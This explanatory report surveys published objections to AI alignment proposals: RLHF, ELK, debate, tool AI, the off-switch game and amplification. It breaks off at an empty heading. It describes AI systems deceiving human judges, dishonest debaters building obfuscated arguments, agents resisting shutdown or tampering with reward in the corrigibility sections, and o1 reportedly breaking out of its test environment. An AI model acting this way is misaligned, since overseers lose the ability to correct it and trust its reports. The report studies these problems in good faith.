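# Do published objections to AI alignment proposals get answered?

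## Alignment proposals, objections and what counts as an answer

AI alignment is research into making AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can write a program that defines "helpful" or "honest", so developers train a system on a stand-in, such as examples or ratings, and hope that whatever scores well on it is also what they had in mind. A proposal is a published plan or method for closing the gap between the stand-in and what developers intend. An objection is a published argument or experiment meant to show that a proposal fails, falls short or does harm. Whether objections get answered depends partly on where people publish them and a good deal on what counts as an answer.

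Four proposals come up often. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of the current era and says all the leading labs use it.

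In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still pick the honest side.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is primarily the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, though the term also covers a family of suggested solutions. For example, a model guarding a building might work out that a thief has tampered with the cameras but still report that all is well, if its training rewarded answers that matched what the owners could see on the screen.

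Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research describes the "reverse engineering" form of this work, in which researchers split a model into interacting components, state what each one computes, and check that the components cause the behaviour. Someone with such an explanation could in principle predict what the model will do in a new situation, or find a bad goal before the model acts on it.

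### Where objections appear, and who has to reply

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, where authors who dismiss a reviewer's objections risk rejection, but this pressure lasts only a few weeks. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, asked its 2026 reviewers to list a paper's weak points and put questions to the authors, and let them request extra experiments of limited scope. Authors had about three weeks, from 11 November to 3 December 2025, to reply and revise before the final recommendations. At the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), reviewers mark each change they want as either critical to their recommendation or merely helpful, and the authors' replies are public at once. TMLR's *AE guide*, written for the editors who handle papers, also lets them ask authors to respond to signed comments from outsiders.

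Still, reviewers only make recommendations. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) urge conferences to open a track for refutations and describe one ICLR 2025 submission as an example. Schaeffer had alleged in a public comment that its authors suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the chair and gave the paper a spotlight. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their anecdotes probably have another side.

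Once a paper is accepted, that leverage disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper and no way for a trusted party to attach a correction. In one of their examples, from RLHF, a 2020 OpenAI paper on learning to summarise gave a formula for how far a model's outputs shift when one draws *n* of them and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. According to the paper, this shift equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Later work showed that the formula gives only a loose upper bound. Other researchers had meanwhile used it in their own studies, including some on what goes wrong when training relies too heavily on a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had gone back to check whether those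 studies' results change.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes reproduction studies, including failed ones, an official track of the conference's December 2026 meeting, with TMLR reviewing the submissions. The track takes only reproductions of work published since 2025 in top conferences and journals, so it excludes critiques of older alignment proposals and objections that are arguments rather than replications. The conference has accepted arguments in its position-paper track, where Schaeffer and colleagues published theirs.

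Critics can also bypass conferences by posting papers on arXiv, where researchers share work without waiting for peer review. Nobody has to reply, and ICLR's rules excuse authors from comparing their work with papers that exist only on arXiv, since they may not know of them. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer-science section now requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted a review article or position paper before hosting it. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a critic can still post an experiment that breaks an alignment method without review, but may have to get an essay arguing that the method could never work past reviewers first.

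Much of the argument about alignment takes place on two linked websites. LessWrong is an open discussion site. The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, is more selective, and all its posts and comments also appear on LessWrong, according to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. As of 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment on the Forum without review, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The same page presents immediate publication and reader voting, which takes the place of peer review, as an improvement on journals. Votes can push a criticism to the top of a thread, but they can't make the post's author reply.

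LessWrong's users have quarrelled for years over whether authors owe their critics a reply. Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter, held that if an author leaves a simple request for clarification unanswered, readers should conclude that the author has no answer. On this view, replying is a small burden when a post is sound, because one short clarification ends the exchange. Oliver Habryka, the site's head administrator, rejected any duty that general in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, the August 2025 post that barred Achmiz for three years. Habryka granted that authors usually feel obliged to reply, and guessed that an acceptable reply takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. If that guess is roughly right, a rule that authors must answer everything would let one persistent critic use up an author's working week, though without the rule a correct objection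 can go unanswered indefinitely.

### Three kinds of objection

Some objections are that a method fails in principle, however well people carry it out. According to the subtitle of *Norms at a Price* (2026), for example, alignment based on reinforcement learning "can promise conditional compliance at best". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites a bolder paper in *AI & Society*, whose title calls interpretability and alignment "fool's errands" and claims a proof that controlling misaligned language models is the most anyone can hope for. To answer an argument like this, a defender has to find a false premise or change the method so that one of the premises no longer applies. Good results with today's models don't answer an argument about much more capable ones.

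Other objections rest on experiments. A critic runs the method, or something close to it, and reports that it does not work as claimed. The defender can then dispute the set-up, repeat the test or fix the method. The same paper can face both kinds of objection, and a case from outside alignment shows why it is useful to distinguish them. An award-winning 2022 paper claimed that dataset condensation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller artificial one, could yield models that protect privacy and still perform well. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues replied that statistical tests found no gain in privacy over a naive baseline, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than it concluded. A better experiment might have answered the first objection but could not have fixed the proof.

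Critics also object that pursuing a proposal does harm, even if the proposal works. Research meant to make AI safe may also make it more capable or easier to sell, or make its developers overconfident. These claims are the hardest to settle because they depend on what would have happened without the research. The two sides may even agree on the facts. Arb Research lists one research programme that looks for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that improve alignment and capabilities together. Its supporters see the capability gains as an advantage, but someone who thinks capabilities are already growing too fast would see them as harmful.

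### Seven outcomes

An objection, once published, can meet with any of these fates.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rebutted | Someone showed that the objection was wrong. |
| Repaired | Defenders changed the proposal so that the objection no longer applies, perhaps only under stated assumptions. |
| Absorbed | Defenders accepted the objection as a known limitation and work went on. |
| Fatal | Defenders gave the proposal up because of the objection. |
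| Overtaken | The proposal lapsed for other reasons before anyone settled the objection. |
| Ignored | The public record holds no reply from the proposal's defenders. |
| Untested | The objection concerns systems or conditions that do not yet exist, so evidence cannot yet settle it. |

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. For instance, a rebuttal need not find a mistake in anyone's reasoning. Researchers warned in several papers, including one in *Nature*, that generative models would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier models. Critics showed that this result depended on the assumption that each new model trained only on the previous model's output, with all the real data discarded. When models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and artificial data, they degraded little or not at all. The original conclusion still follows from its assumption,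 but the critics rebutted the forecast about future AI. A verdict of "rebutted" therefore means little without the exact claim it applies to.

The labels "fatal" and "overtaken" differ only in why people stopped working on a proposal. Researchers seldom say in print that they have abandoned an idea, let alone credit a critic for it, so the choice between the two labels is often based on little evidence. An "untested" objection can also have another label. For example, defenders may accept an objection about superhuman systems as a limitation years before anyone can build a system to test it.

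### An example: fooling the judge

One objection is that an AI system can fool a human judge. RLHF trains a model to give answers that human raters score highly. Suppose a model can answer a hard question in two ways. One answer is correct but awkward and full of caveats, and a rater gives it 6 out of 10. The other is wrong but well written, and gets an 8. Training makes the wrong answer more likely, and the rater doesn't notice the error. The more the model knows that the rater doesn't, the more often this can happen. The objection also applies to debate, where a judge picks the winner, and it is the problem ELK starts from.

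Researchers have a stock name for this objection, "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors", and funders pay for work on it. Arb Research's review includes it in a handful of standard problems that it lists beside research programmes. The problem appears beside reverse engineering, monitoring of models' written reasoning, better preference data, safer reinforcement learning and several others.

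A reader could conclude from this record that the objection has been absorbed, because the defenders agree that it is a real limitation and are working on it in public. On this view, a critic could not reasonably ask for more.

Another reader counts an objection as answered only when the problem is gone. This reader sees naming a difficulty as a step before answering it, and takes a list that shows the same difficulty in one programme after another as good evidence that nobody has answered it yet. If a developer writes in a paper's limitations section that human raters make mistakes, and then releases the model anyway, this reader thinks the developer has ignored the objection. The two readers have the same facts but disagree about whether an answer has to remove the problem or only acknowledge it.

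The weaker test distinguishes cases better. Under the stronger test, nearly every open problem in the field would count as "ignored", and that label would no longer separate a developer who admits a flaw from one who never responds. But the weaker test favors defenders, because they can pass it with a one-sentence acknowledgement. A verdict of "absorbed" should therefore be accompanied by whether the problem is still there and whether anybody did anything differently because of it.

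It also matters who counts as a proposal's defender. For ELK, the obvious defender is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the problem. No organisation has that role for RLHF. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents at the labs work on steering models through training on their outputs, which includes RLHF. For OpenAI, it found no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. A critic of RLHF may get a dozen replies from individuals but no authoritative defence of the method.

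### What the public record leaves out

Well-known disputes probably make replies look more common than they are, because an objection often becomes well known when somebody important replies to it or when the proposal is already famous. An objection that twenty people read and nobody answered is usually forgotten. Some objections never become papers. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten its rival only because its authors had tuned the rival badly. The researcher said publicly that the community would not value a paper on the point, and documented it only on Twitter.

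People often settle disagreements privately, by email, in shared documents or over lunch, and a critic who is persuaded this way rarely posts a note about it. Arb Research went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post for its review, but it used only public information and warns that this makes its picture inaccurate by an unknown amount. Public threads can also be incomplete, because LessWrong lets established authors bar particular people from commenting on their posts. One commenter on *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, the post that announced these tools, objected that authors could remove comments or shut people out without leaving a visible sign.

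Silence is even harder to interpret. An author may think an objection too weak to answer, or may not know how to answer it. Some authors have changed jobs, and some never saw the objection. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how a co-author of a long post on interpretability research could not reply to comments on it because they were not a Forum member. The rules have since changed to let authors join the discussion on the Forum when a member promotes their posts there. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some authors dismiss criticism in blog posts until people lose interest, which they can do because their papers are peer-reviewed and the blog posts are not. Outsiders can't tell these reasons for silence apart, and the label "ignored" does not imply any particular one.

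## Tool AI, the off-switch game and amplification: objections from 2012 to 2018

In three of the earliest disputes about alignment, critics and defenders answered each other in public, but none of the disputes ended because one side persuaded the other with its reply.

### AI that advises but does not act

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a powerful AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. The Institute wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, whose highest-scoring outcome people would also like.

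Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the argument for a Friendly AI design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. He proposed "tool" AI as a safer alternative, which he thought the Institute had overlooked. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Almost all software could already run as a tool, so he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

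Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft. He thought Karnofsky was wrong about tool AI but agreed that the Institute had never clearly explained why in writing. Yudkowsky published an explanation the next month. He mainly argued that "summarise the calculation for the user" hides most of the difficulty. To explain a plan, an AI has to model the user and choose among many explanations by some criterion, which can go wrong just as an agent's goal can. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost.

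Yudkowsky added that people often couldn't check a tool's advice. A chess program, for example, may choose a move by searching a tree of billions of positions. He also said that most software, unlike Google Maps, doesn't leave the decision to the user. A car's stability control, for instance, acts without the driver's approval. He concluded that building a safe tool would require the same specialists as building a safe agent, so the Institute's work would not be wasted either way.

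Four years later the independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose out to agents even if tools were safer, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for half the time each decision takes. However fast the machine becomes, the pair can never work more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the reviewer faces no such limit. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents.

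By then Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had taken the silence of AI experts as a sign that they had good reasons not to worry, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one of those reasons. After getting to know researchers in the field, he decided that most had not thought about the question. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions.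 He still thought the tool approach had some potential. He does not list Yudkowsky's 2012 reply among his reasons for changing his mind.

Developers have since moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted, and their leading models now write and run code, use websites and finish long tasks with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because users want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

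Karnofsky was still right that one can often swap the last step. The same language model can suggest a command for a person to run, or run it. But he expected programmers to write the first step too, so that they could see what the system was maximising and would have no reason to suspect trickery in the summary. In a language model that step comes out of training, and a user who reads the model's advice can't inspect the calculation behind it. Tool AI's forecast was therefore wrong. Its safety claim lost much of its support without anyone having tested it on the sort of system Karnofsky had in mind, so this report classes the proposal as overtaken by events.

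### Why an uncertain robot would defer

If people keep building agents, they will want to be able to switch them off. But an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing that reason by making the agent unsure what its goal is. Co-author Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, became the idea's best-known defender.

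In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants *U* to be high but doesn't know its value. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible. Without the human, then, the robot can get max(E[*U*], 0). Now suppose that it defers to a human who knows *U* and chooses rationally. She allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger. On average that is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

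E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot free information about *U*, which can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

The proof assumes that the human doesn't make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 and the human judges wrongly 20% of the time. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers, the human correctly allows a good action with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Deferring is therefore worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, so the robot defers. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 7.5, so the robot acts without deferring.

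| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring, human wrong 20% of the time | Value of deferring, human never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Acting and deferring to the human have equal expected payoffs when the robot is 80% sure the action is good, which is also how often the human is right. Above 80%, the robot trusts its own judgement more than hers and acts. At 10%, it turns itself off, because the payoff is 0, compared with an expected −8 for acting and −1 for deferring.

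Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a milder assumption about human error, that it happens mostly when little is at stake, but they found the same trade-off. They defended it with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warned designers against making robots too uncertain about what people want, because such a robot is safe to switch off but not very useful.

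### A robot with a mistake in its code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the robot's uncertainty is wrong. The off-switch game is one case of CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains that researchers have since renamed CIRL "assistance games" because "cooperative" has another meaning in game theory.

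In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe move worth 1 and a risky move worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot reads the −50 as +54. The faulty robot believes the risky move is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that move whatever the human tells it. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the risky move is worth −50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the remaining cases, so her average payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

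An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot has no reason to stop. Carey then supposed that engineers hard-wire obedience. The human can order the safe move and shut the robot down if it makes the risky one. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without a fault and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the situations in which the switch works will do so. Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. When the reward was large, even a robot without the fault shut down and did nothing useful. When the reward exactly made up for what the robot would lose, the robot left the switch alone if avoiding it brought a slight net loss. If avoiding it brought a slight net gain, the human lost again.

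None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the human might want. Carey's complaint was that people need an off switch most when assumptions like this one have failed. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify line by line, and that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so he was asking for the approach to be repaired, not abandoned. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presented Carey's work as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work.

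### Fully updated deference

A robot without any bug might also stop deferring once it has learned enough. Yudkowsky and MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out. (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles.)

Suppose an AI has two equally likely theories of what people value. Pursuing the correct one achieves 10, pursuing the wrong one achieves 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 6. If people try to switch the AI off, it lets them, because shutdown is worth 6 and guessing between the theories is worth only 5 on average. This is the argument for deference, and it works even though people are less capable than the AI. But the AI could instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then pursue that theory for 10. According to Arbital, an AI that can foresee this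 has a reason to resist shutdown now, long before it has finished learning.

If one of the theories is correct, people seem to have lost nothing, because they get 10 instead of 6. But if both are wrong, the AI settles on the less bad of two wrong goals, expects to learn nothing more, and treats any attempt to correct it as an obstacle. Its uncertainty gives its makers some extra time, but they still lack an off switch that works when they have made a basic mistake.

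Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In the conclusion of their 2016 paper, they called it an important limitation that the robot could learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. If the robot had other sources of information, they wrote, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

Russell replied at length in 2022, when the blog Astral Codex Ten explained the dispute to general readers and printed comments from both sides. The post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), records three disagreements, two of which Yudkowsky partly conceded. The post had said that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell answered that this is true only of systems made entirely by deep learning, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also uses old-fashioned search.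 Yudkowsky replied "Fair enough", though he doubted that such methods could point an AI at things in the real world. The post had also said that telling an AI to learn human values only moves the problem up a level, since someone must still write the rules for learning them. Russell answered that this is clearly progress, like writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing them in your head. Yudkowsky agreed that it was progress towards an AI with the right goals, but not towards one that people can switch off.

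Russell and Yudkowsky did not resolve the third point. Russell said that the argument assumes an AI that has ruled out the truth from the start, which a sensible designer would never build. An AI that begins with a broad range of possibilities will act cautiously and ask permission while it narrows them down. Even if it ends up slightly wrong, he argued, people could get 99.9% of what they want, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still badly wrong. He thought that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needs switching off, which is different from building one that allows itself to be switched off.

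Astral Codex Ten identified the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if that can happen, and otherwise Russell's does. The exchange stopped there. Some researchers accept that uncertainty won't keep an AI correctable forever, but think it might do so for long enough to be useful.

Later work has mostly spelled out the conditions under which an agent accepts shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent respects shutdown if four assumptions hold. The agent must be able to infer a hidden variable in the model from what it observes, have control over whether it shuts down, and know whatever else the human can see. The human must never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, a condition the toddler in the car doesn't meet.

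*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with a negative result about agents that only maximise expected reward. In its model, shutting down earns 0 forever, but some states that people would call catastrophic earn slightly more than 0 because the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The agent can also tamper with its reward to get a high score permanently. However unsure it is about the state of the world, such an agent has no reason to shut down. This result is close to Carey's objection, but in a much more general setting. It doesn't refute *The Off-Switch Game*, whose robot is uncertain about the reward itself.

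The definition of the shutdown problem has also become less demanding. When Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues first defined it in 2015, they wanted agents that tolerate or assist any attempt to turn them off and that repair a broken off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires good behaviour only in specified circumstances, and it lets an agent encourage people to shut it down if its own actions would lead to catastrophe. A robot that shuts down for a competent adult but not for a toddler fails the 2015 definition and could meet the 2026 one, depending on which circumstances the designer specifies.

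Researchers have absorbed Carey's objection. They now state openly the assumptions he attacked, and they have continued to work on assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, for example, discussed his work on them on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Yudkowsky's objection, fully updated deference, is harder to classify. Russell replied to it, but his reply depends on the AI starting with a set of possibilities broad enough to include what people really value, and being able to reason about all of them. Until someone writes down such a starting set for a powerful system, both the objection and the reply remain untested.

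### Amplification and the missing design

Paul Christiano took a different approach, in which people stay involved at every stage of making an AI more capable. A person begins with a simple AI assistant. In the amplification step, the person works with many copies of it, splitting a hard question into easier ones for the copies to answer. In the distillation step, engineers train a new assistant to do alone, and faster, what the person and the copies did together. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new assistant. If the first assistant is trustworthy and each step preserves this, the last one should be trustworthy too, even if it is much more capable than the person.

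Yudkowsky wrote down his doubts in March 2018 and later published them, with Christiano's comments inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. His overall complaint was that whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with part of it but seemed to make another difficulty worse. He could see no single version of the scheme in which everything worked at once.

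If engineers train the assistant only on short, simple tasks, it can imitate a person more faithfully, but copies of it then have to break a hard problem into thousands of tiny pieces, and something may get lost between them. Longer tasks avoid this problem, but a person's work on them is harder to imitate. A defender can answer either worry without answering both. To answer Yudkowsky's complaint in full, Christiano would have needed a design with every choice fixed, and in 2018 the scheme was still an outline.

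Yudkowsky also doubted that a machine could imitate people well enough. He called it "a pretty huge ask" for the imitation to stay intelligent and decent even as one small part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies. As a later commenter pointed out, language models have since weakened the part of this objection about intelligence. Trained to predict human writing, they imitate intelligent people far better than most researchers expected in 2018. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't test whether the imitation would stay decent through many rounds of copying and recombination.

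Defenders and critics of amplification also disagreed about the learning method. Defenders stressed that each new assistant is only a little more capable than the last, so a trustworthy system of nearly equal ability is always available to help train the next one. Critics who shared Yudkowsky's worries replied that even the first assistant needs a powerful learning method, which might produce a system with goals of its own. Even if defenders are right that small steps keep an AI trustworthy, that doesn't show how to get a trustworthy one to start with.

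Nobody ran the amplification cycle long enough to settle the main objections to it before researchers turned to large language models, which acquired much of their ability directly from human text instead of through repeated amplification. Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and took up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Yudkowsky later raised objections to the whole field similar to those against amplification.

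## Debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments, 2018 to 2026

Debate began as a relative of amplification. Geoffrey Irving was looking for ways to break a hard question into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly, and he told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme". The best-known objection to debate came in 2020 from a team that included one of its inventors, and researchers were still proving theorems about it in October 2026.

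### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

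In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice and Bob debate where a human should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and climate in the world, because the debaters pick out the one line of argument that matters. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting.

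To see how far debate might extend a judge's abilities, "AI safety via debate" replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI proposes a solution and this program checks it, the pair can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. A debate with many rounds can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

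The proof treats a PSPACE question as a game. The answer is yes if Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on, the judge ends up agreeing with her. In symbols:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements the debaters make in turn, and *H* is the judge. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

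Counting prime numbers shows how this saves the judge work. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She also gives the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 splits a single number remains, so the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

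Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. They stressed that the complexity results were only an analogy for what people and real AI systems could do. The theorem assumes perfect play, so Bob must always know which half is wrong.

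### A flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried the game with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the tricks dishonest debaters used and the rules the team added to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the team made each side state a set of claims and then argue about one of them. Others said something vague early and later chose whichever meaning suited them.

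Cross-examination was the remedy for vagueness. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so it can't tailor its answer, and a debater who changes their story will contradict the copy.

One trick still worked under all the new rules. Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, and neither she nor Bob knows which single step is wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but the judge has time to check only one step. If Bob picks a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99.9% of the time. Even a judge with time to check 100 steps would miss the flaw 90% of the time.

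The judge can't simply distrust arguments like this. Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are correct, and a dishonest Bob claims that there is a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge checks a step and again finds nothing wrong. If the rules then favour Alice, she can get away with lying in other debates, but if they favour Bob, long but correct arguments lose. Barnes and Christiano, who called the flawed kind obfuscated arguments, saw no way to tell the two cases apart without checking a large share of the steps.

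Cross-examination doesn't help, because it catches debaters who change their story, and Alice doesn't need to change hers. She can commit to every detail of all 1,000 steps at the start and answer every question consistently. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she isn't hiding it from Bob.

Bob could know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. If Alice says that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, one of these statements must be false. To know which, Bob would have to factor the number, which nobody can feasibly do. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much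 harder than testing for primes.

They were more worried about the physics questions they had been using, such as one about icebergs, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one of them. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

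Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The new finding was that ordinary debaters could often create this situation in plain English. It also made the complexity results less promising. In theory, cross-examination extended debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people could trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument was wrong, either because the argument was small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified this way, and that amplification had the same problem.

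### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version of debate that works for an honest debater with limited computing power. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob goes through all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the human checks that step. For a 1,000-step argument, each debater does roughly 1,000 steps of work and the human does one.

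They proved that an honest debater can win this way even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could give feedback on a long legal contract after reading only a few sentences of it. The result also holds when human judgements vary at random, and they checked the main theorem for that case in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

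However, doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument. That is feasible for 1,000 steps but not for a trillion, and much of debate's appeal was that the debaters could go straight to the disputed part of an argument too long for anyone to write. Barnes and Christiano had considered a similar scheme in 2020. They wrote that if the debaters had the resources to check every step, one could skip the complicated debate and give both sides' complete proofs to a model trained to imitate a human. Doubly-efficient debate therefore addresses the problem only for arguments of manageable length.

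### Betting on the subclaims

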